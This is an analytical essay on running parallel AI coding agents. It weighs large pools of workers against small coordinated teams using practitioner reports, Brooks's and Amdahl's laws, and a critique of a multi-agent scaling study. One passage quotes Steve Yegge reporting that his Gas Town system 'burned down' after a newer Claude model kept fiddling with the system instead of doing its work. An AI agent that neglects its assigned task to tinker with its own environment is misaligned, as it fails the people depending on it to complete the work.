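# Managing parallel AI agents: small coordinated teams and large pools of workers

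## The two positions and what they disagree about

Parallel AI agents are AI programs that work on the same project at the same time, directed by one person or by another program. Most of the experience with them comes from software development. According to *The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026), most developers in the autumn of 2025 still worked with a single AI assistant, typing a request and waiting to read the answer before typing again. *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) reports that by December 2026 an engineer on the team behind Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, might have as many as 50 agents running at once.

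People who manage parallel AI agents disagree about how to use them. Some would plan projects around as many agents as they can run. Others think the outcome depends much more on how well someone divides, checks and merges the work than on the number of agents. Several advocates on both sides sell the tools they discuss, and few offer measurements.

### What a coding agent is

The programmer Simon Willison defines agents in *What is agentic engineering?*: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Software sends a language model the user's request and a description of the available tools, such as a file editor or a command line. The model responds with a tool call, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses its next call. A coding agent has tools for writing and running code, so it can write a function, run the tests, read the error and try again. Claude Code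 from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are well-known examples. The verifier is whatever determines that the work is correct, such as a test suite, an older program whose output the new one has to match, or a human or AI reviewer.

The record of those calls and results keeps growing, but a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. Models read and write text in tokens, units roughly the size of a short word, and a job's cost is usually measured in tokens. The number of tokens a model can take into account at one time is its context window. In March 2026, Willison wrote in *16 posts tagged "parallel-agents"* that the limit was usually about 1,000,000 tokens, hardly higher than two years before, and that models often score better on benchmarks below 200,000. A large codebase can exceed either figure.

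A single agent also takes one step at a time, so if forty unrelated bugs need fixing, the last one waits for the other thirty-nine. Osmani, a software engineer who writes about managing agents, adds that a single agent lacks specialisation. He says an agent that sees only the database file writes better database code than one handling the whole program. That fits with what Willison reports about long contexts, though Osmani gives no measurements.

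### How several agents share a project

One of Osmani's demonstrations, a small bookmarks manager, uses the usual arrangement. A lead agent, the coordinator, splits the request into three jobs and starts three other agents, the workers. One writes the database code while another writes the rules for checking input, and each leaves a short report. The third waits for both reports because it needs them to write the part that connects the database code to the input checks. The whole job used about 220,000 tokens.

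If two workers edit the same file at once, one can overwrite the other's changes. Developers therefore often give each worker its own copy of the code, usually in a Git worktree, which is an extra working directory that shares the project's history. Anthropic recommends worktrees for Claude Code when tasks touch the same files. Claude Code's "agent teams" feature doesn't isolate agents this way, so the user has to give each agent a different set of files.

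Agent teams do have a shared task list. Each task has a status, and a task that depends on unfinished work stays blocked until that work is done. The agents can also message each other. In another of Osmani's demonstrations, one agent builds a search service and sends the exact format of its results to the agent building the search page. That format is an interface, the point where one agent's part has to fit another's. The extra communication costs money. Anthropic warns that teams use more tokens than workers that only report back, because every teammate is a separate copy of Claude.

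In the final merge step, a person or an agent combines the separate copies into one program, resolves conflicts where two workers changed the same lines, and runs the tests on the result. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a preview feature of its Antigravity coding tool, bundles much of this: named agents, a message board and a verifier.

Plenty of parallel work needs no coordination between agents. In November 2025 Willison had six terminal windows open, each with an agent following the same instruction to apply the same upgrade to a different plugin. Those six agents were a pool, meaning interchangeable workers with no roles and no communication. A coordinated team has assigned roles and a set way of exchanging information and merging its work. People use the word "swarm" for both, which has confused the argument.

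### The case for large numbers

Agents don't have to be recruited, they work through the night, and starting another takes moments. This makes it easy to treat the number of agents as the thing to maximise.

In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and heads it at Anthropic, ran five sessions in terminal tabs and another five to ten in a browser, according to Osmani (2026), in *Your AI coding agents need a manager*. By June he was running far more agents. "This morning I was managing maybe a few hundred," he told a conference audience, adding that on some days it was thousands or tens of thousands, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code …*. Other copies of Claude, rather than a person, prompt these agents, and Cherny often wakes to find that they have already acted on a batch of ideas. He also said that Anthropic's code output had grown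 eightfold since the start of the year. That figure measures volume, comes from a company that sells the tokens agents use, and does not separate the effect of more agents from the effect of better ones.

Workers can be very cheap to run. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had groups of agents rebuild the SQLite database engine from its manual. Wilson Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that all the workers in the cheapest run cost $411, though the coordinating agents, which used a more expensive model, cost more than twice that. Using many workers can also save time. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained its Kimi K2.5 model to start up to 100 helpers for itself and reported that this cut execution time by a factor of up to 4.5, which is a real gain but far less than a hundredfold.

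Steve Yegge, a software engineer with forty years' experience, states the position bluntly. He told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that Claude Code runs a chatbot in a loop, and that his own system, Gas Town, runs Claude Code in a loop. He described this as "More AI times more AI times more AI" and called it "the solution to everything".

Gas Town, which Yegge launched around New Year 2026, organises many copies of Claude Code as a town, with a mayor, "polecats" that take short, well-specified jobs, a "crew" that handles longer design problems, and a "refinery" that handles merges. Yegge's rule is to look only at agents that have finished. He once panicked when he couldn't find about 30 queued tasks, then realised that a swarm had completed them all. About eight in ten of the hard problems he hands out get done, and the other two get lost, sometimes permanently. He has also had to kill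 320 copies of Claude Code on his own machine. He accepts this waste because he wants throughput.

Gas Town has become weaker evidence for large pools of agents. In a note to *Welcome to Gas City* (2026), Yegge says that by May he had moved all his work to a successor, Gas City. In August, in a passage Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that he had only ever used Gas Town to build itself, and that it "effectively burned down" after a newer Claude model kept fiddling with the system instead of doing its work. Gas Town, the best-known argument for large pools, therefore left no outside product that anyone could judge. In *From Vibe Code to Fleet Mode* (2026), Yegge still expects companies to run entire businesses with fleets of agents.

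### The case for method

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan (2025) of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argues that in 2025 "running multiple agents in collaboration only results in fragile systems". Yan's example splits the work of copying the phone game Flappy Bird between one agent that builds the moving background and another that builds the bird. The background agent misreads its task and builds something that looks like Super Mario. Giving the agents the original request and the full history of the work helps with the misreading, but neither can see what the other is currently doing, so they may still choose different visual styles. Yan argues that every action carries unstated decisions, and that whoever merges the work has to deal with the conflicts between them. Yan recommended having one agent do everything in sequence and, for very long jobs, having another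 model compress the history.

Ten months later, Yan's position had shifted. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that a reviewing agent catches an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin submits, about 58 per cent of them severe, and that it works best when it starts without the coding agent's history. Cognition had also deployed a "manager" Devin that splits a large task among "child" Devins. Yan still wants code to be written in a single thread, and calls free-form networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction". But child agents that each build a piece seem to be writing in parallel, so the rule now looks more like one decision-maker than one writer. Yan objects that the much-publicised builds of a web browser and a C compiler by groups of agents had a simple test of success, which most real software lacks.

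Kent Beck, the programmer who devised Extreme Programming, has a different complaint. In *Genie Lessons* (April 2026), he described a session with a tool that set a coordinator, an implementer and a verifier to work on a data structure he wanted to be easy to read. He spent the session watching which agent was doing what and wondering when to interrupt. He had asked for readable code, but wrote that "instead I had a coordination problem". He thinks customers want a changed system and do not care how many agents changed it. This is one man's account of one session, but the toolmaker sponsored it, so Beck had little reason to exaggerate the trouble.

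Osmani treats running parallel agents as ordinary management. He compares agents that edit neighbouring code without agreed boundaries to five engineers working in one file. He has one agent own each proposed change, redivides the work whenever two agents might touch the same file, and settles shared interfaces first, with a human in the lead. He would also cap the number of active agents at what a person can review. He puts the best team size at three to five and says three focused agents consistently outperform five scattered ones. He gives no data for either claim, and his own set-up in January had seven to ten sessions. The programmer Geoffrey Litt, whom Willison quotes, rejects the manager's role. Litt would rather work like a surgeon, doing the central work himself while agents prepare and tidy up around him.

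### How far apart they are

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, says that much of her team's work is deciding how to split a job before the agents start, because an agent without that planning produces something "not great for everyone else". Yegge created a separate role for merging. In February 2026 he expected such roles to disappear as models improved, but by May he had admitted, in a remark he reproduces in *Steve's Press*, that this "didn't happen". Lin, who runs some of the largest groups of agents anywhere, suspects that their ability to scale comes from planners and workers each keeping a small, uncluttered context, "more than from parallelism itself".

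Neither side defends using a large, unorganised pool of agents on a job whose parts depend on each other. They disagree about whether a manager should spend the next hour starting twenty more agents or redividing the work among those already running. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (2026) describes how Oskar Groth, a Mac app developer, redivided the work and ended up with more agents too. While his agents ran separately, he was the only link between them, copying bug reports from one to another and trying to remember what each was working on. From late August he gave each project one coordinator, which starts the other agents and builds nothing itself. In two weeks his agents made more commits (saved changes) to one of his apps than he had made in five years.

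### Three comparisons

Both sides tend to cite evidence for the wrong comparison. The first question is whether splitting a job among several agents beats giving it to one. Yan's Flappy Bird argument and Moonshot's speed-up both bear on this. The second is whether a coordinated team beats an uncoordinated pool of the same size. Cursor's test comes close to this comparison. Lin ran an old and a new version of the company's system on the same task, with the same models and time limit, and the new version scored higher with every mix of models. But both versions had coordinators, so the test compared better coordination with worse and included no true pool. The third question is whether a large team beats a small one. Brooks's law, the old warning that adding people to a late software project makes it later, bears on this question.

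Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Even if three agents beat one, thirty could do worse than three if the job has only three separable parts. Even if a team of eight beats a pool of eight, a single agent might beat both on a job where every step depends on the last. A pool can do well when the parts are independent, as with Willison's six plugins, where a coordinator would have had little to coordinate. Osmani's line about three focused agents and five scattered ones compares groups that differ in both size and organisation. Even if it is true, a manager with five scattered agents cannot tell from it whether to drop two or brief all five properly.

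### Four measures of "better"

"Better" can mean a higher-quality result, less elapsed time, fewer total tokens across all the agents, or less time that a person spends briefing, answering questions, reviewing and merging. In an invented example, a company has to move 60 report pages to a new format and tries it two ways.

| | One agent | A coordinator and ten workers |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that pass the final check | 56 | 59 |
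| Elapsed time | 10 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Total tokens | 6 million | 11 million |
| Human time | 40 minutes | 2 hours |

The team produces better work and finishes sooner, but the single agent uses fewer tokens and takes less human time. A company with a deadline tomorrow morning would choose the team, while a lone developer with no deadline would choose the single agent and let it run overnight.

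Token counts are also an imperfect measure of cost. Lin reports that every mix of models in Cursor's test produced similar quality, but costs ranged from $1,339 to $10,565. In the cheapest run, the coordinating agents produced a small fraction of the tokens but accounted for about two-thirds of the cost.

Human time is the easiest of the four to leave out because no provider bills for it. Groth now describes himself as the bottleneck in his system, and Yegge takes naps throughout the day because managing his agents exhausts him. Better tools can save some of that time. In *ParallelPilot*, Hosn (2026) found that a planning and monitoring display let 16 participants finish 63 per cent more short coding tasks, although they did not feel significantly more in control of the agents.

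## What theory predicts about adding agents

Most theory about teams of AI agents goes back to two older arguments, Brooks's law about programmers and Amdahl's law about parallel computers. Fred Brooks formulated his law after managing the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system that had more than 1,000 people working on it at its peak. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) objects to planning in man-months. Three people working for four months cost the same as twelve people working for one, but they don't make the same progress. Brooks thought people and months were interchangeable only when the workers didn't need to communicate, as in picking cotton.

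### Why added staff slow a late project

Someone experienced has to train each newcomer, so training effort grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. Workers whose parts must fit together also have to talk, and if every part needs coordinating with every other, the effort of coordinating grows with the number of pairs. Some tasks can't be divided at all, and Brooks thought this was true of much of software because debugging goes one step at a time.

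In Brooks's worked example, three people have four months to do a job of 12 man-months, but the first month's work takes them two months. Nine man-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two people work on the job that month. In the fourth month, five people have one month to do seven man-months of work. Brooks concluded that the product would be as late as if the manager had added nobody.

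In Brooks's example, training new people doesn't by itself make the late project later. Five people can do the remaining seven man-months of work in 1.4 months and finish 4.4 months into the project, while the original three would have needed five months. Adding people delays the project only if redividing the job and testing it again add about three more man-months. Brooks did expect both to take a lot of effort, and he introduced his law with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously".

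McConnell (1999) questioned the evidence for Brooks's law, since many late projects began with hopeless estimates and nobody knows how they would have gone without the new staff. According to an essay in Communications of the ACM, the law describes bad management and holds only when managers add people without adapting the organisation. Nobody can rerun a human project with two more programmers to answer McConnell's objection, but an experimenter can make that comparison with agents by giving the same job to the same model with three agents and then with five.

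### The surgical team

Brooks liked small teams but thought them too slow for very large systems. OS/360 took about 5,000 man-years. He estimated that a team of ten would have needed ten years to build it, even if each member were seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer and easier communication made the team another seven times as productive.

Brooks took his solution from a proposal by Harlan Mills, which gives each segment of a large job to a team organised like a surgical team. A "surgeon" specifies, designs and writes the program. A "copilot" knows all the code and challenges the surgeon's ideas, while the others handle testing, tools, documentation and records. The surgeon has the final say, whereas in an ordinary pair each programmer owns half the program and has to bargain with the other over the boundary. With 200 people in such teams, only the 20 surgeons have to be coordinated,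 and one architect designs the whole system. Brooks could cite only one small trial, which had gone very well. Geoffrey Litt wants to work as a surgeon supported by agents, and Wu, Liang and Hu built a version of the team staffed by agents, described in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026).

Brooks had learned the value of having few designers from a mistake he made on OS/360. One manager wanted ten people to write the system's specifications in ten months, three months longer than the schedule allowed. Another offered 150 people, who he said would otherwise sit idle, and promised to meet the schedule. Brooks chose the 150. They also finished three months late, and he estimated that the lack of unity in their design added a year to debugging.

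### Which premises carry over

Some of this doesn't apply to agents. A manager doesn't have to hire them and pays nothing for an agent until it is started, so there are no 150 idle workers to keep busy. Brooks (1995), in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, stressed morale and "team fusion", a bond that he thought a project lost when a company moved it to another laboratory. It is hard to see what either would mean for copies of a language model.

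Training an agent takes minutes rather than months, but each new one still has to read its instructions and the relevant code. If that takes 50,000 tokens, 100 agents use 5 million before any of them writes code. They can all read at once, and no experienced colleague has to stop work to teach them, so training adds much more to the bill than to the elapsed time. In Brooks's example, if the two added workers needed no training and redividing the work took no time, the team would finish after 3.8 months, within the original deadline.

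That proviso is most of what remains of the law. Using agents doesn't make a job divisible if its steps depend on one another. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agent collaboration, starts from the same distinction. One agent can water the garden while another goes shopping, without either needing to know about the other. But when parts of a job interact, improving each one separately may not improve the whole. According to the paper, a team uses more resources in total but is justified by its speed. In the paper's test on routing robots that could collide, six agents searched about twice as fast as one in the median case.

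Brooks's lessons about interfaces also apply to agents. On OS/360 every programmer received the full project workbook, which grew to more than 10,000 pages. David Parnas taught that programmers work best when they see only the interfaces of other people's modules. In 1975 Brooks dismissed this as a "recipe for disaster", but twenty years later he wrote that "Parnas was right, and I was wrong". The case for Parnas looks even stronger with agents, because a 10,000-page workbook would fill much of a context window or overflow it. That is also an argument against Walden Yan's advice to give every agent the full history of the work. But Brooks still warned that programmers who don't know what an interface means will write bugs. An interface can also omit something important. In Yan's Flappy Bird example, few people would have thought to include visual style.

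### Counting the links

A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. If all communication passes through one coordinating agent in the group, only *n* − 1 pairs communicate directly.

| Agents | Possible pairs | Links through a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 7 |
| 16 | 120 | 15 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 |

These figures count possible links, not messages, as Wu and colleagues point out. Simon Willison's six plugin agents had 15 possible links but exchanged no messages. The number of messages agents send has to be measured. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) found that the number of messages rose with team size in groups of up to five.

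A coordinator also has to read whatever passes through it. If 99 workers each send a 2,000-token report, it has to read 198,000 tokens. Willison says models often do worse beyond roughly that length. Adding a layer of coordinators reduces the load on each one. One coordinator over nine others, each with ten workers, still makes 100 agents and 99 links, but no agent deals with more than 11 others.

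Mieczkowski and colleagues use the theory of distributed systems, in which many computers share a job, to predict a trade-off. A coordinator that assigns the work prevents two agents from editing the same file, but the whole team may then wait for its slowest member. If the agents choose their own tasks instead, a fast agent can pick up work that a slow one hasn't started, but the agents send more messages and their work conflicts more often.

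Collisions may be worse among agents than among people because copies of one model tend to reason alike. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) examines agents that share a limited resource. The overload is predictable when each agent decides independently at random, but agents that all reason the same way from the same history move together and overload the resource more often. The same could happen with a shared task list. Ten agents choosing at random among ten tasks would start between six and seven different ones on average, while ten that reasoned identically would all start the same one.

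### Amdahl's law and the cost of coordination

In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), Gene Amdahl was sceptical about building computers out of many processors. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he put the sequential share of real programs at about 40 per cent. He thought that programmers might halve this share but would probably never cut it to a third of that level, and that parallel machines would therefore never be more than five to seven times faster.

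Under Amdahl's law, if a share *s* of a job is serial, meaning its steps have to happen one after another, *n* workers need *s* + (1 − *s*)/*n* of the time that one worker needs. If 10 per cent of the job is serial, adding workers can never make it more than ten times faster. If half is serial, the limit is twice as fast.

Amdahl's formula leaves out coordination. Suppose that one agent would need 100 hours for a job, 10 of them serial, and that each pair of agents holds up the work for six minutes, or 0.001 of the total. As a share of the single agent's time, the elapsed time is then

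0.1 + 0.9/*n* + 0.001 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

Ten agents finish the job fastest, in 23.5 hours. A team of 43 or more is slower than one agent, and 100 agents take 506 hours, including 495 hours of coordination. If everything instead passes through a coordinator and each agent after the first adds six minutes, the last term becomes 0.001 × (*n* − 1), the best team size rises to 30, and the job takes 15.9 hours. All the values are illustrative. The table gives the speed relative to one agent.

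| Agents | No coordination cost | 0.001 per pair | 0.001 per added agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.2 | 4.8 |

The choice of structure hardly matters with five agents, but with 30 it determines whether the team is worth having. Because the best number of agents depends on how they exchange information, it makes little sense to look for that number before choosing a structure.

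Gunther (2008) derives the version with overhead for each added agent in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*. His model is of computers, and he compares its coordination term to Brooks's law. If *κ* is the overhead per added worker, the best size is the square root of (1 − *s*)/*κ*, which gives 30 here. The processors exchange data in pairs, but Gunther still reaches this formula because he spreads the exchanges across them. A flat team whose agents all communicate at the same time could therefore also follow the gentler curve. The harsher curve fits work that has to queue, such as merging changes one at a time into a single shared copy of the code. Gunther notes that performance commonly falls beyond the peak when programs write to shared data, and agents editing the same files are in a similar position.

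A coordinator is not always better. If it spent an hour on each agent instead of six minutes, the fastest team would have nine or ten members and be only 3.6 times faster than one agent, which is slower than ten agents talking freely at six minutes a pair.

Reducing the serial part speeds up the work more than adding agents does. If a coordinator spends six minutes on each agent, cutting the serial part from 10 per cent to 5 raises the speed-up from 6.3 to 9.0, while the best number of agents only rises from 30 to 31. In a software project, the serial part includes settling the interfaces and waiting for a person to make a decision. This supports the managers who would spend the next hour redividing the work.

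*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) modifies Amdahl's law differently, multiplying the number of agents by an efficiency factor *E* below 1. At *E* = 0.5, ten agents count as five. The paper recommends improving the division of work and the efficiency of coordination before adding agents. The formula supports improving the division of work first, but only partly supports putting efficiency ahead of adding agents. Doubling *E* has the same effect on speed as doubling the number of agents, though twice as many agents cost roughly twice as much to run. A constant *E* also means that extra agents never slow the job down, which is hard to reconcile with agents that overwrite each other's files.

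Gustafson's law gives advocates of large numbers a good theoretical reply. Amdahl fixed the size of the job, but people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. If the serial part stays the same while the parallel part grows with the number of workers, 100 workers do about 90 times as much as one in the same time. Boris Cherny's overnight agents, working through batches of ideas, fit this picture better than Amdahl's. But Gunther observes that linear gains have proved hard to achieve in practice, and the argument works only if someone wants the extra output and can absorb it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) includes the difficulty of absorbing output in its model of human teams. The more each person's agents produce, the more everyone else has to integrate, so adding a person creates more work for the others as agents become more capable. The paper predicts that companies will therefore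 move to smaller, more autonomous teams.

### Many attempts and many parts

A manager can also give every agent the same job, rather than a share of the work, and keep the best result. If each of *n* attempts succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a verifier picks out a success whenever there is one, the manager's chance of getting a success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, ten attempts give the manager an 89 per cent chance.

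That figure depends on the attempts failing independently. Suppose half the jobs are impossible for the agent and it succeeds 40 per cent of the time on the rest. Its average is still 20 per cent, but ten attempts succeed on only about 50 per cent of jobs. If it always solves one job in five and never solves the others, ten attempts solve no more jobs than one.

Copies of one model can give very similar answers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) uses a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent agents a correlated group is worth. For *n* agents, the estimate is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* runs from 0 for independent answers to 1 for complete agreement. On hard multiple-choice questions, *ρ* was about 0.97 for copies of a small Qwen model before they communicated, which makes 30 copies worth barely more than one. On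 word problems with numerical answers, *ρ* started at 0.51 and rose to 0.78 after the agents revised their answers. Mixing models from different families reduced the correlation, but changing how the agents communicated did not raise the limit on how many independent agents a group was worth. These were small models answering exam questions, and agents that write whole programs have more ways to differ, so the exact figures probably don't transfer to coding.

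A weak verifier causes a different problem, because it accepts some wrong work. Suppose it accepts all correct attempts and a tenth of wrong ones, and the manager takes the first attempt it accepts. Ten attempts at *p* = 0.2 then give a correct result 69 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent with a perfect verifier, and a hundred attempts raise that only to 71 per cent. On a harder job, where one attempt in fifty is right, about five in six accepted results are wrong. More agents don't help, because they supply more wrong work for the verifier to accept.

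When every part of a job has to be right, the job is less likely to succeed the more parts it has. If each part is right with probability *q*, and the errors are independent, all *n* parts are right with probability *q*^*n*. At 98 per cent per part, a job with 16 parts is entirely right 72 per cent of the time, and a job with 100 parts only 13 per cent. Brooks makes the same point in *The Mythical Man-Month*, where he writes that the chance of every task going well becomes "vanishingly small".

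One agent writing all 100 parts faces the same multiplication, so this isn't quite the argument for a single agent that people sometimes take it to be. A team does worse only if dividing the work makes each part less reliable, for instance because an agent can't see a decision another agent has made. If that lowers *q* from 98 to 97 per cent, the chance that all 100 parts succeed drops from 13 to 5 per cent.

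Retrying can make a job with many parts much more likely to succeed if each part is checked before the merge. If each of the 100 parts gets a reliable check and one further attempt when it fails, the chance that all are right rises from 13 per cent to 96 per cent, for about 102 parts' worth of work on average. A manager who checks only the finished whole and restarts after each failure may need up to 23 complete attempts to reach the same chance of success. The calculation assumes that checking a part on its own can find everything wrong with it, but errors at the interfaces between parts often appear only after the merge.

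### Predictions that experiments can test

- Jobs with mostly independent parts should speed up most as agents join, and chains of dependent steps should hardly speed up at any team size. A team that raced through a strictly sequential job would count against Amdahl's law.
- For a job of fixed size, elapsed time should fall, level off and eventually rise. If coordination is the cause, the turn should come later in teams that need fewer exchanges or can hold them at the same time.
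- Total tokens should grow even while elapsed time is falling, because every agent has to load its own context.
- Teams with assigned parts should have fewer conflicts over files than flat teams but lose more time waiting for their slowest member.
- Repeated attempts should help most where the verifier is strong. If correlated errors are the main obstacle, adding a different model should help more than adding another copy of the same one.
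- Checking parts before the merge should beat checking only the finished product, by a margin that grows with the number of parts. The advantage should shrink where most of the errors lie at the interfaces.

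## Experiments comparing one agent with several

Suppose three agents with 10,000 tokens each do better than one agent with 10,000. The team may have done better because it divided the work well, or because it used three times as many tokens. An experiment with matched compute would give the single agent 30,000 tokens, so any remaining difference would come from organisation. A manager who can pay for the extra tokens may not care why the team did better, unless they have to choose between starting more agents and letting one agent work for longer.

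Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describe the largest experiment designed to match compute. They ran 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and a way of organising the agents, with the same prompts and tools throughout. The models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and older or smaller ones such as GPT-5 nano.

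### Five ways to organise the work

- The single agent works alone and keeps everything in one history.
- In the independent team, three agents work without communicating, and a final step strings their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote. This is a small pool.
- In the centralised team, a coordinator gives work to three workers, reads what they return and can send them out again, for up to five rounds.
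- In the decentralised team, three equal agents debate for three rounds and try to agree. This is a flat team.
- The hybrid team has a coordinator, but its workers can also send each other a limited number of messages.

The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark, and how far the best and worst teams departed from it.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
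|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
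| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The changes are relative to the single agent's performance. On the finance questions, the centralised team succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time, 80.8 per cent more often than the single agent. Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3 per cent.

The independent team came last on five of the six benchmarks. This comparison is closer than Cursor's to a test of a coordinated team against a pool of the same size, with the independent team as the pool. But the pool was weak because it had no verifier, and repeated attempts help when a verifier picks out the good ones.

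### Why finance gained and crafting lost

Kim and colleagues looked at the records of individual runs to explain the two extremes. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite onto the crafting grid and made the wall, all in three turns. The centralised team split this into three jobs. One agent researched the recipe, which takes a single lookup. Another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. The third made the wall. Two of the three jobs were pointless, but the agents still used part of their budget on messages about them.

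The finance questions typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. On one about a merger, the single agent got superficial results from the news, didn't get very deep into company filings, and then followed leads one at a time until its seventh turn. In the centralised team, one agent covered news and regulation, another read the filings, and a third assessed the effect on the companies' operations. Each could begin without the others' findings, and the coordinator combined the three reports at the end.

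This is roughly what Amdahl's law predicts, although the law concerns speed and the experiment measured success. The two are related because an agent with a limited number of turns gets more of the work done if it works faster.

Kim and colleagues also rated each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1 and estimated that teams stop helping at about 0.40. This threshold is a poor guide because the rating partly reflects how much worse the teams performed, so it can't be used to predict those losses. The rating also barely distinguishes the finance benchmark (0.41) from the crafting benchmark (0.42).

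### The 45 per cent threshold

The study's best-known result is a rule of thumb that adding agents is unlikely to help, and may well hurt, if a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of a set of tasks. A strong single agent leaves less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordinating several agents remains.

The 45 per cent comes from a statistical formula fitted to all the configurations. One term raises the predicted success as the number of agents grows, and another lowers it as the single agent gets better. The two cancel out at a single-agent success rate of about 45 per cent. But the estimate for the first term is very uncertain, and its true value could be zero or negative, so the threshold could lie some way above or below 45 per cent.

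The evidence for the second term is also weak. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the second term was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.105). The term for single-agent success on its own was still significant (*p* = 0.004). They treat this as confirmation of the threshold, but it mostly confirms that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

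The individual scores are more persuasive than the formula. On the same 20 software repairs, GPT-5 nano completed one working alone and five to seven in a team. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 14 working alone and six to 11 in a team. Because the tasks were identical, their structure can't explain why teamwork helped the weaker model and hurt the stronger one.

Kim and colleagues report that the threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94 per cent of the 16 cases they checked on the two coding benchmarks, where each case paired one model with one benchmark. Their published scores give 15 correct predictions if each single agent is compared with the best of its four teams. Choosing the best of four noisy scores favours the teams, though, and 13 predictions are correct if the single agent is compared with the average of the four. In six cases, the best team and the single agent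 were only one task apart. Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems about right.

### Were the budgets really equal?

Coordination made the runs much longer. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and Kim and colleagues define overhead as the increase over that figure.

| Organisation | Average turns | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
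| Single agent | 7.2 | none |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% |

These percentages match the growth in turns exactly, though Kim and colleagues describe them as extra tokens and people often quote them that way. Success per token fell too, by a factor of about three for the centralised team and five for the hybrid.

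Those figures are hard to reconcile with matched compute. The hybrid team succeeded almost as often as the single agent, so its success per token could fall to a fifth of the single agent's only if it used about five times as many tokens. The listed settings also suggest unequal compute, since they limit the single agent to ten steps but allow the centralised team up to 45 (three workers taking three steps each in each of five rounds). Kim and colleagues say that they equalised reasoning tokens and gave the single agent extra rounds to compensate. Perhaps the equal budget covered reasoning but not messages.

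If the teams did get more turns, their losses on PlanCraft are more convincing, because they did worse even with the extra turns. The finance result is less convincing, because some of the 80.8 per cent gain may have come from having about 28 turns instead of seven. Running a single agent with 28 turns would test this.

### Small teams, few coding tasks and older models

The main experiment had no team with more than four agents, so it provides little evidence about pools of 50 or 100. Kim and colleagues ran a side test with two Gemini models and up to nine agents. The weaker model did best with seven agents, while the stronger one did best with fewer when its agents debated as equals. The researchers also fitted a curve that predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, and concluded that teams hit a hard limit beyond three or four agents. But teams of three in their data averaged 11.4 or 26.1 turns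 depending on how they communicated, so the curve doesn't separate the effect of team size from that of structure. The weaker model's peak at seven doesn't support a limit at four either.

The evidence on coding is limited. Each coding benchmark contributed only 20 tasks, so a typical score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The declines of 2 to 15 per cent on SWE-bench Verified are averages over several models, which makes them more reliable than individual scores, but they all come from the same 20 repairs. Each repair also involves a single issue in an existing program, so a decline when three agents work on it together is not evidence against giving 20 agents a separate bug each.

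The formula explains about 37 per cent of the variation in success between configurations (a cross-validated *R*² of 0.373). A version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measures together add very little. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarises an earlier analysis of 180 configurations, which included no coding benchmarks and reached 0.513.

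On the benchmarks used to build it, the formula correctly predicted the best of the five arrangements in 87 per cent of held-out cases. Kim and colleagues also tested it on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using the web-search benchmark. For each one, the formula wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would do best.

Kim and Liu write that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times with a coordinator. These figures estimate how mistakes spread through the record of a run, not how many more answers were wrong. The teams' task failure rates were around 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. Error amplification by itself did not significantly predict success (*p* = 0.658), although it had a detectable effect in combination with the single agent's success rate.

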